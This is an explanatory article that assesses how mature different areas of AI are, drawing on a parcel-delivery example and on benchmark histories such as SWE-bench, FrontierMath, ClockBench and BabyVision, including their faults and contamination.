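# Which parts of artificial intelligence are mature and which remain open: perception, language, decision-making, human behaviour and strategic interaction

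## Background: predicting, deciding and interacting

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for work that would otherwise require human perception, language, planning or judgement. Some parts of the field have progressed faster than others. Some researchers consider image recognition and language processing largely mature, but see three other problems as open: making good decisions over time, predicting how people will behave, and acting well among others who pursue their own goals. Most descriptions of this division date from before 2025, and AI systems have changed considerably since then.

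### Four tasks in one company

A parcel delivery company meets all four kinds of task in an ordinary day.

Before a delivery company moves any parcels, it has to read addresses, some of them handwritten or half torn, and the notes that customers type ("neighbour at 14, not 16"). These are perception and language tasks. They are comparatively well suited to machines because each label has a right answer that a clerk could write down in advance, and a mistake on one label does not change the next label.

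Routing the vans has neither feature. Twenty stops can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, but routing software finds short routes without trying them all. The main difficulty is that the options change during the day. A van that starts in the north cannot make a noon collection in the south, a road closes at eleven, or a driver runs out of permitted hours with six parcels still aboard. Researchers call this sequential decision-making, which means choosing a series of actions in which earlier choices change what is possible later. Nobody can tell at 9 a.m. whether a turn made then is right or wrong. By evening the company knows how the day went, but not how it would have gone if the van had turned the other way.

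A delivery also requires someone to open the door. To estimate which customers will be at home, the company needs a behaviour model, which predicts what people will do rather than what they ought to do. A customer who booked a ten o'clock slot ought to be in at ten, but may not be. Records of past deliveries help, but the company's own habits have shaped them. If its vans have only ever called at a house in the morning, the records don't show whether anyone is there in the evening. A text message announcing the van may also keep someone at home who would have gone out, so acting on a forecast can change the behaviour being forecast.

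Finally, the company must set its price. Suppose it and one rival can each charge £5 or £4 a parcel. If both charge £5, each earns £500 a day. If both cut to £4, each earns £300. If only one cuts, it earns £600, while the other keeps its less price-sensitive customers and earns £350. The company therefore earns more by cutting if the rival charges £5 (£600 against £500), but more by staying at £5 if the rival cuts (£350 against £300). This is a strategic interaction, in which each party's best action depends on what the others do. If neither firm chooses at random, there are two stable outcomes, in which one firm cuts and the other stays at £5. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. We cannot tell from these earnings which of the two outcomes will occur, and each firm would prefer to be the one that cuts. Old price records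 are also an unreliable guide, because they show how the rival responded to the company's old prices.

### How the systems learn

Most systems that read addresses are built with supervised learning, which fits a model to examples paired with the right answers. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, engineers feed in a photograph of a label, compare the output with the correct address, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the network usually reads new labels correctly, provided they resemble the training examples.

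A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. People don't have to label the data for this training, because existing documents already show which piece comes next. To produce text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece; a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason, which in practice means writing out intermediate steps before the answer.

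An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and observes what follows. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. For a delivery van, the situation is its position, the parcels aboard, the time and the traffic, and the action is the choice of next stop. A language model can serve as the core of an agent. A program describes the situation in text, the model writes a command, and the program runs it and returns the result as more text.

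Nobody has a list of right answers for a whole day's driving, so supervised learning is of little use here unless the engineers settle for copying experienced dispatchers. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trying actions and using the rewards that follow. The reward might be the number of parcels delivered by six o'clock, less the cost of fuel. That single number reflects dozens of separate choices, some good and some bad, so it doesn't show which ones to change. Trying actions is also expensive, because the company has to send a van down a bad route to find out how bad it is. Simulators and games remove most of that expense. So do tasks with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can check automatically, such as a passed test or a won game. Software tasks provide thousands of these signals, while the delivery company gets only one parcel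 count per van per day.

### Who has drawn the line, and when

CAIDA's *AI Systems for Decision-Making* states the division most directly. CAIDA, the University of British Columbia's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action, has over 100 professors as members. The paper grants that machine learning has made enormous progress on perception, from speech recognition to biometric security. But it argues that AI would not be "solved" even if machine learning worked as well as it possibly could, because anyone with a reliable predictive model then wants to use it to decide how to act.

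Whether the delivery company should send a van depends on the cost of a wasted trip as well as the prediction. Suppose a model correctly gives a 60% chance that a customer is at home at ten, and a delivery today is worth £3 more than one tomorrow. If a wasted trip costs £4, the company should send the van, because it would gain 20p on average. If a wasted trip costs £5, it should not send the van, because it would lose 20p on average.

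CAIDA does not date the statement, but it probably predates the rise of chatbots, because its list of recent successes leaves them out. The centre existed by November 2020, when *Playing the long game with AI* (Davidson, 2020) profiled its director, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a game theorist whose team had worked on a large American auction of broadcast spectrum.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb had made a similar argument by 2018. They split a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgement, which assigns values to the possible outcomes and selects an action. USAFA ECE's *Prediction Machines*, course notes on their book of the same name, describes AI's contribution as "a single, critical component of intelligence: prediction".

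According to *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023), most of AI's success stories involve accurate prediction, as in image, speech and text recognition, while most of its failures involve automatic decisions. The paper's examples of failure only partly support this claim. Unfair justice decisions and discriminatory hiring fit it, but racist image labels and offensive language from chatbots look more like failures of perception and language. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025), a paper on control, makes the narrower claim that predictive models are not yet widely used in sequential decision-making, partly because they have led to disappointing decisions.

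Two broader surveys of the field support the same view. James Manyika co-chairs AI2050, a research initiative, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, includes generalizability, causal reasoning, multi-agent systems and agent cognition among the problems whose solution would make more powerful AI possible. Ordinary perception is not among those examples, but this is weak evidence that it is mature, because Manyika was listing problems to work on and did not claim to be comprehensive.

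The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a more detailed assessment in March 2025, the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). Twenty-four researchers produced it, with a survey of 475 others, two thirds of them academics. The chapter on agents, written in late 2024, says that the aims of the founders of multi-agent research thirty years earlier, including complex coordination and long-term reasoning, "have not been fully realized". It describes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn alongside one another, as a large area of research in which it found no clear direction or application. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel also contrasted impressive breakthroughs in speech and image processing with poor long-term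 planning, gaps in causal reasoning and an inability to learn continuously. But the panel did not regard language as finished, and its chapter on factuality calls the problem of false statements "far from solved".

CAIDA and the economists distinguish forecasts from choices, a conceptual point that no test result can refute. The AAAI panel instead described systems as they stood in 2024 and early 2025, and new systems can make such a description obsolete within months.

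The conceptual point also has a weakness, because it treats machine learning as a way of making predictions, while reinforcement learning, which is also machine learning, produces a policy. CAIDA's members anticipated this objection. They replied that reinforcement learning depends on random exploration, which for an autopilot would mean crashing drones until the system had learned to fly, and that it tends to yield "black box" solutions that are hard to check for safety. Both problems are serious, but they are practical rather than conceptual. A sufficiently realistic simulator would avoid the crashes, though it would not make the solutions easier to check.

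Human behaviour fits the division between prediction and decision worst. Guessing who will be at home is a prediction, so under CAIDA's division it belongs with what machine learning handles, yet the wider claim counts human behaviour among the open problems. If predicting behaviour is hard, that must be because people are inconsistent, leave thin records and react to whatever the company does, not because of the step from forecast to action. Neither survey gives much support for calling it an open problem, since Manyika's list omits it and none of the AAAI panel's 17 chapters is devoted to it, although one covers AI and cognitive science.

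### What has changed since

The AAAI chapter on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) argues that an agent that only observes the world passively, through text or video, cannot learn to make decisions and act for itself. That was a fair objection to language models trained only on documents, but developers now also fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. One researcher in the area told AIhub that this use of reinforcement learning has recently drawn a lot of attention, and the AAAI panel's chapter on reasoning cites a 2025 paper on the technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model that issues commands, sees the results and receives a reward when they pass a check is not a passive observer, even if it acts in a computer's file system rather than the physical world.

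The effect shows in the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* reports that agents' success rate on real computer tasks rose from 12% to around 66%. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports a rise from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work by typing commands. The same edition of the Index still lists multi-step planning as a weak point, and says a leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Scores on unrelated tests are not directly comparable, but reading a clock is a perception task, so any classification of perception as mature needs to explain this result.

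Expert opinion may also lag behind what AI systems can do. Henry Kautz, who chaired the AAAI chapter on factuality, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that the perception of AI "lags about a year or two behind the technology", among AI researchers as well as the public. His fellow panellist Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thought that public discussion accepted the hype too readily. Both could be right, about different tasks. The AI100 study, a five-yearly review by an international committee, lends some support to Kautz's remark. Its 2026 panel concluded that few people had foreseen the present state of AI even five years earlier, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

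However, most of the measured gains in acting come from computer tasks, where a program can often check the result. These gains are good evidence about software work, but much weaker evidence about predicting whether a customer will answer the door or responding to a rival that is also adjusting its prices. The mathematics also gets harder when several agents learn at once. The researcher who spoke to AIhub works on this problem and described it as intractable without added assumptions about either the structure of the game or the kind of equilibrium that counts as a solution.

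## What it means for an AI task to be mature

Whether the usual division holds depends partly on what "mature" means. Someone who calls the parcel company's address software mature could mean any of five things, and the software could be mature in one sense but not in another.

### Five meanings, each with a test

In the simplest sense, an AI task is mature when software matches people on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. For example, a company might give the software and some experienced clerks the same 1,000 labels, which neither has seen before. The software fails if the clerks read more of them correctly.

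Software that reads labels as accurately as the clerks may still not be reliable enough for everyday use. If the company handles 20,000 parcels a day and the software is 99% accurate, it misreads 200 labels a day. Before switching it on, the managers should write down how many misrouted parcels a month they can accept, then check every parcel and count the misrouted ones. The software fails if the count goes over the limit.

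Software that passes this count may still fail on unusual inputs, because an ordinary month may contain few strange labels. It may also fail on adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause mistakes. To test for this, the company could pay someone to make labels that a clerk reads easily but the software misreads. If that person finds a trick that works repeatedly, the software fails this test even if its average accuracy is high.

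Engineers might instead call a task mature if they have a theory of when the method works. They have to state the conditions in advance, for example by claiming that the software correctly reads every address printed in black letters at least 3 mm high. One misread address that meets the conditions refutes the theory.

Finally, people sometimes call a method mature because it improves predictably with more data and computing. To test this, engineers train several small versions, fit a curve to their error rates, and publish a forecast for a version with ten times the data before they train it. The forecast fails if the result falls outside the stated margin. An accurate forecast wouldn't show that the system works well, since a system can improve exactly as predicted and still misread a third of the labels.

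### Draughts

Draughts, or checkers, comes about as close as any task to passing all five tests. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) reported a computer proof that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions. The work ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break from 1996 to 2001.

The team worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the results they already had at each step. This covered 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached one of those positions. The forward search could skip most positions because, to prove that a player can avoid losing, it needs only one good move for that player at each turn, though it must consider every move the opponent might make. The team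 estimated that the forward search covered roughly 100 trillion positions, a tiny fraction of the total.

A game can be solved at three levels. It is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved, as draughts is, if we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game. It is strongly solved if we know the result from every position.

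The team's playing program, Chinook, was much stronger than any person by 1996, so draughts passed the comparison with people eleven years before the proof. Everyday play is also dependable, though it slows when a game leaves the stored part of the proof, because the program then needs about two minutes to search for the continuation. No adversary can beat the strategy from the opening. Unusual positions are less safe, because the proof may not cover a fifteen-piece position set up by hand. The proof also does not always show how to win after an opponent blunders.

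The proof is the theory of when the method works, and a single loss under the standard rules would refute it. The team could count exactly how many positions each extra piece would add, but could not so easily predict when computers would be able to handle them. The eight-piece database took seven years to compute, and the project then stopped because the remaining work was too hard. In 2001, computing the same database took a month.

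Draughts does this well because its rules never change and both players see the whole board. Van drivers in real traffic have neither advantage.

### Software coding

Coding has no comparable proof, and until early 2026 developers commonly judged models' coding by a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench (2023) took reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

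The best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, more slowly than before. The slowdown resembled benchmark saturation, in which the best systems score too high for a test to tell them apart, although about a fifth of the problems remained unsolved. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the test.

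Many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

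The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

The other reason was that models did solve some problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't. The model had apparently learned of it from the project's release notes. This is contamination, which means that the training data contained test problems, their answers or information that gives the answers away. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies, and for some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the problem's wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identifier alone.

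OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew this recommendation too.

Some of these faults helped the models, because thin tests let incomplete repairs pass. The human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. Thin tests were the most common complaint for 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about a quarter with other faults. If those other faults always blocked a correct answer, no model could score much above 75%, yet one scored 80.3%. If the reviewers were right, the model passed some of these broken tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or because the repairs were in its training data.

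Coding is therefore harder to call mature than draughts, largely because good evidence is missing. Neither audit reports how engineers would score under the same conditions, so the comparison with people is unsettled. The benchmarks also leave out much of everyday work. OpenAI points out that the original reports and fixes often came from long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors, while a model taking the test gets only the written description.

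The closest evidence on unusual inputs comes from computer security. ExploitBench measures whether a model can write code that exploits software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, describes a second version of the benchmark built only from flaws of the previous three months, in case the older ones were in the model's training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's score fell from 100% on the original to 39% on the second version. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

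No theory predicts which faults a coding model will repair. Programmers can instead test each repair afterwards, which is useful, but the audits found that tests written by experienced developers often reject good code and sometimes accept bad code. Nobody has shown that the models improve predictably, either. A rise of 57 points in eight months is fast, but it would count as predictable only if someone had forecast it, and a test with this many faults could not confirm the forecast.

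### FrontierMath

Mathematics shows how quickly a much harder test can saturate. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, the hardest of which could take a specialist several days. A program checks only the final answer, usually a number or formula that is very hard to guess.

In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, though connection errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Days later the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated,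 according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

However, the problems changed during this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. If every fault made the official answer unreachable, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and Astra's 98% are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference between them overstates the improvement.

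Comparing one model's scores on both sets gives a better idea of the effect. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. Something besides the problems, such as the model's settings, probably changed between the runs. Epoch scores models on the problems it has not published, 48 in the old set and 41 in the new, and 35% of 48 is about 17. Even if all 17 survived and the model also solved every corrected problem, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. The post also reports that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, so the old set was a fair guide to which model was better, although its scores were a poor measure of how good each model was.

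The errors also undermined a careful estimate of what models could not do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) pooled every run it had on the easier tiers. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems, and all the runs together had solved 57%. Epoch guessed that even with more attempts, those models would never get past 70%. It assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty, and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models. Since 42% had errors, some of those problems may have been unsolved only because the answer key was wrong.

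Contamination seems a smaller problem in mathematics than in coding. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. If these had leaked into training, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. Epoch AI found that it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the others, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

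### The AI effect and the opposite error

People also stop counting a task as AI once machines can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once core problems of the field, but became ordinary engineering once the products worked. Tesler's theorem, a well-known summary of the effect, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it relied on brute force.

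Some philosophers defend this kind of reclassification. Learning how a program works can indeed be a good reason to revise one's view of what the task required. The draughts proof used almost no knowledge of the game beyond its rules, and it would not help with a task such as routing a van. But the AI effect also distorts lists of open problems. If finished tasks are removed, the list only ever contains things machines do badly, and the field can seem to be making no progress.

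The idea of an "AI-complete" task led to a different mistake. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for any one problem would give a fast method for all of them. An AI-complete task is supposed to require general, human-level intelligence, so a machine that could do one could do the rest. Before 2013, researchers commonly put computer vision, language understanding and coping with unexpected circumstances in this class, and some added translation.

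Language models can now translate, but leading models still have trouble reading analogue clocks. So either translation was never AI-complete (so hard that solving it would mean solving AI as a whole), or machines have mastered only a restricted version of it. Anyone who prefers the second explanation needs to say in advance what the full version requires, because otherwise no achievement could count against the claim that translation is AI-complete. Nobody has proved that any task is AI-complete, because most of the candidate tasks have no exact definition.

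The opposite error, which is at least as old, is to mistake a score for the ability it is meant to measure. In 1963 a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won one game against a capable player. Schaeffer and colleagues recount how people exaggerated this win until they were claiming that draughts was solved, more than forty years before it was.

A more recent case is OpenAI's o3, which scored 25% on FrontierMath before the public could try it. According to the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's lead mathematician expected it to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The smaller o3-mini then scored 32% using a programming tool, but was nowhere near gold-medal standard. According to a reply to the post from Epoch's side, o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's own run, and Epoch did not know how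 OpenAI had obtained the higher figures. Extra computing, tools or taking the majority answer from many attempts could all have contributed.

Later models are far stronger, but a high score on one test still does not establish a broader ability. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost completed Tier 4, resolved 3% of them, and the other four resolved none. People had not answered these questions either, so the result does not place Astra below human mathematicians. The task also differs from Tier 4, which requires a final answer that the problem's author already has, while each Erdős question requires a complete proof or disproof that a computer can check.

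## Perception and language: what works and what still fails

Recognising images, transcribing speech and processing text improved early, mainly because these tasks suit supervised learning well. By the time computers were fast enough, people had taken billions of photographs and put a vast amount of writing online. Each photograph or sentence could serve as an example with a right answer, so engineers could measure the error on every one.

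### Training an image classifier

An image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as cat, dog and van. A computer stores a small colour photograph as a grid of perhaps 224 by 224 dots. Each dot has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the photograph is about 150,000 numbers. The first layer of the classifier's neural network combines neighbouring numbers and responds to simple features such as edges. Later layers combine edges into shapes, and shapes into parts such as wheels or ears. These features emerge as training adjusts the network's weights; engineers do not program them. The last layer produces one score for each category.

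A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The training program compares them with the correct label using a measure of error called the loss:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a far larger loss than a hesitant one.

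An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss, and the program adjusts the weights before the next batch of photographs. After training, engineers test the network on photographs they held back.

### Next-word prediction

A language model trains with the same formula, but its categories are words or parts of words. Real vocabularies are large. A small Qwen model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026 has about 248,000 entries, but three words are enough to show the calculation.

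Suppose the text so far is "The van is", and the only possible next words are "late", "full" and "purple". The model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The next word in the document is "full", so the loss is −ln(0.245), or 1.41. This is worse than the loss of 1.10 that a model would get by giving each word a probability of one third.

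| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| late | 2.00 | 66.5% | 1.33 | 36.2% |
| full | 1.00 | 24.5% | 1.76 | 55.1% |
| purple | 0.00 | 9.0% | −0.09 | 8.7% |

For the correct word, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is its probability minus 1, and for each other word it is the probability itself. Subtracting these slopes from the scores gives the "after" columns, and the loss falls to 0.60. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the weights, which change the scores. It also averages the loss over every position in a very large collection of text.

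To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal more, including facts. It cannot reliably complete "The capital of Peru is" without having learned that the capital is Lima. But the loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match what somebody wrote, which may be false.

### From ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

The turning point for images was the 2012 ImageNet challenge, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Because many photographs contain several objects, a program could give five labels per photograph and was marked correct if any matched. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that got 15.3% wrong, against 26.2% for the next best team. By 2015 the lowest error rate was 3.6%. The usual figure for human error, 5.1%, comes mostly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the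 categories and then labelled 1,500 photographs himself.

Those scores were partly specific to the test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these, although the ones that did best on the old photographs generally still did best on the new ones.

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. If a customer says "leave it with number sixteen" and the software writes "leave it number sixty", it has dropped one word and replaced another, so the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers, and found that professional transcribers did no better.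 IBM's transcribers then achieved 5.1% on the same calls, compared with 5.5% for IBM's own system. On calls between friends and relatives, the transcribers' rate was 6.8% and the system's was 10.3%. Whether a system had reached "human level" therefore depended on which transcribers it was compared with and whether the callers knew each other.

Models matched human scores on language tests even faster. GLUE (2018) combined nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models passed its human score in about a year. They passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor released in 2019, at the start of 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best systems now match or exceed the human scores on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects.

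Test-makers responded with specialist questions. About a thousand experts wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, published in January 2025. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which is partly why the first scores were all under 10%. According to Stanford HAI, scores rose by 30 points within a year. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the announcement of its K3 model, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3% in July 2026, or 63.0% with tools (Kimi, 2026).

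It is unclear how far scores can rise above that. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the exam's answers in text-only chemistry and biology conflicted with published evidence. The exam also tests knowledge and reasoning far more than language. But a model has to understand a question to answer it, so these scores suggest that reading well-written English no longer limits the best models.

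### Reading a clock

ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether models can read analogue clocks, a skill most people learn at primary school. A model first has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, report the hours, minutes and anything else on the dial, such as the date. In other questions, it has to add or subtract time, turn one of the hands by a given angle, or convert New York time to another city's.

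When ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%. The Decoder reported that models which read a clock correctly almost always got the follow-up arithmetic right too, so the difficulty lay in reading the dial. In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best model scored 50.1%, still 40 points behind people. Agarwal (2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.4 High in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, but gives its score as 50.6%. Much stronger models have been released since then, but their ClockBench scores do not seem to be public, so the 40-point gap may not be current.

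The simplest explanation for models' trouble with clocks is a lack of useful training examples. Photographs of clocks are common, but few captions mention the time, and advertisers often set the hands to about ten past ten. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 further on clock images. The model improved but had trouble generalising to clocks that looked different, whereas people who can read one clock can usually read an unfamiliar one. One of the researchers, Javier Conde, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that "we cannot take model performance for granted", and his team warned that similar failures could matter more in medical images or driving.

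On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that first reasons in writing scored 14.4%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, with 32.8% for the chat version and 11.1% for the high-reasoning one. Describing the dial in words may have made the answers worse, though the versions also differ in other ways.

### BabyVision and the verbalization bottleneck

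*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test of the same suspicion. The team modelled its 388 questions, each with its own picture, on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The model must, for example, choose the piece that fits a gap, follow one line through a tangle, count stacked blocks that partly hide one another, or continue a pattern of rotations. Two experts had to agree on every answer.

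Sixteen adults with degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On the stacks of blocks, no model got more than 20.5% right, while the adults made no mistakes.

The team also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children. According to the chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the three-year-olds scored about 40%, Gemini about 45% and the six-year-olds about 65%. These results do not support Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly". The 20-point gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds amounts to only four questions, so the comparison with adults is more reliable.

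Chen and colleagues blame what they call a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that a model compresses a picture into something like a description before it reasons, and loses whatever cannot be put into words. The description can include "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of an edge. In one question, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini turned each line into written directions, such as left, down and along the bottom, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

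That is suggestive, but it shows only that the model used words and got the answer wrong, not that the words caused the mistake. If they did, we might expect models that answer by drawing to do better. The team adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. The two tests are not directly comparable, and image generators have other weaknesses, but drawing clearly did not avoid the problem. Reasoning in writing also slightly raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score on BabyVision, from 19.5% to 22.2%, although it seemed to hurt performance on clocks.

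Scores on BabyVision have risen a great deal since January 2026. Kimi's figures put Claude Fable 5 at 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.9%, within about five points of the adults' score. Both models could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or solve a maze with a standard search, all without a description in words. The improvement is therefore compatible with the bottleneck theory, because the models could avoid the bottleneck. The scores also measure each model together with image-processing software, while the adults had only their eyes.

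Scores without such tools are a better test of the theory. Qwen reports that its 27-billion-weight model scored 65.7% without running code, up from 28.9% for the model two versions earlier. With code, the new model scored 85.6%. It keeps the basic architecture of the earlier generation, so most of the gain probably came from training. It also has about a ninth as many weights as the largest Qwen3-VL model that Chen and colleagues tested. The bottleneck therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of this kind of network.

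These figures warrant caution because the developers published them themselves, the BabyVision questions are public, and staff from both Moonshot AI and Alibaba helped create the test. Other visual tests remain much harder. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult picture puzzles, the same leading models score between 17% and 23% in Kimi's published results, even though a question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With Python, they score between 34% and 46%. On Kimi's own test of elementary perception, no model reaches 60%.

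### Confident false statements

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It follows naturally from next-word prediction. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known local politician. The model was trained on millions of sentences about birthdays, so it gives nearly all the probability to dates, but it has no good basis for ranking one date above another. The program that produces the text still has to pick one, so it produces a fluent sentence with a date that is probably wrong.

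Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. They propose penalising wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, so it should answer only if p is above 75%.

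Which of two language models looks better can depend on how wrong answers are scored. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A newer small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. The questions were chosen to be hard for earlier models, so the share of false answers in everyday use would be much lower.

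Looking facts up also helps, because a model can copy a date from a reliable page, but it can still misread the page or choose an unreliable one. Hallucination is a small problem for a company that only wants to know whether "neighbour at 14, not 16" means number 14, but it may be the main problem for a company that wants a summary of the law on lost parcels.

### Languages with little text

Most of the roughly 7,000 living languages have very little writing online. Models trained to predict the next word have less text to learn from in these languages, and for many of them nobody has built a test to measure how badly the models perform.

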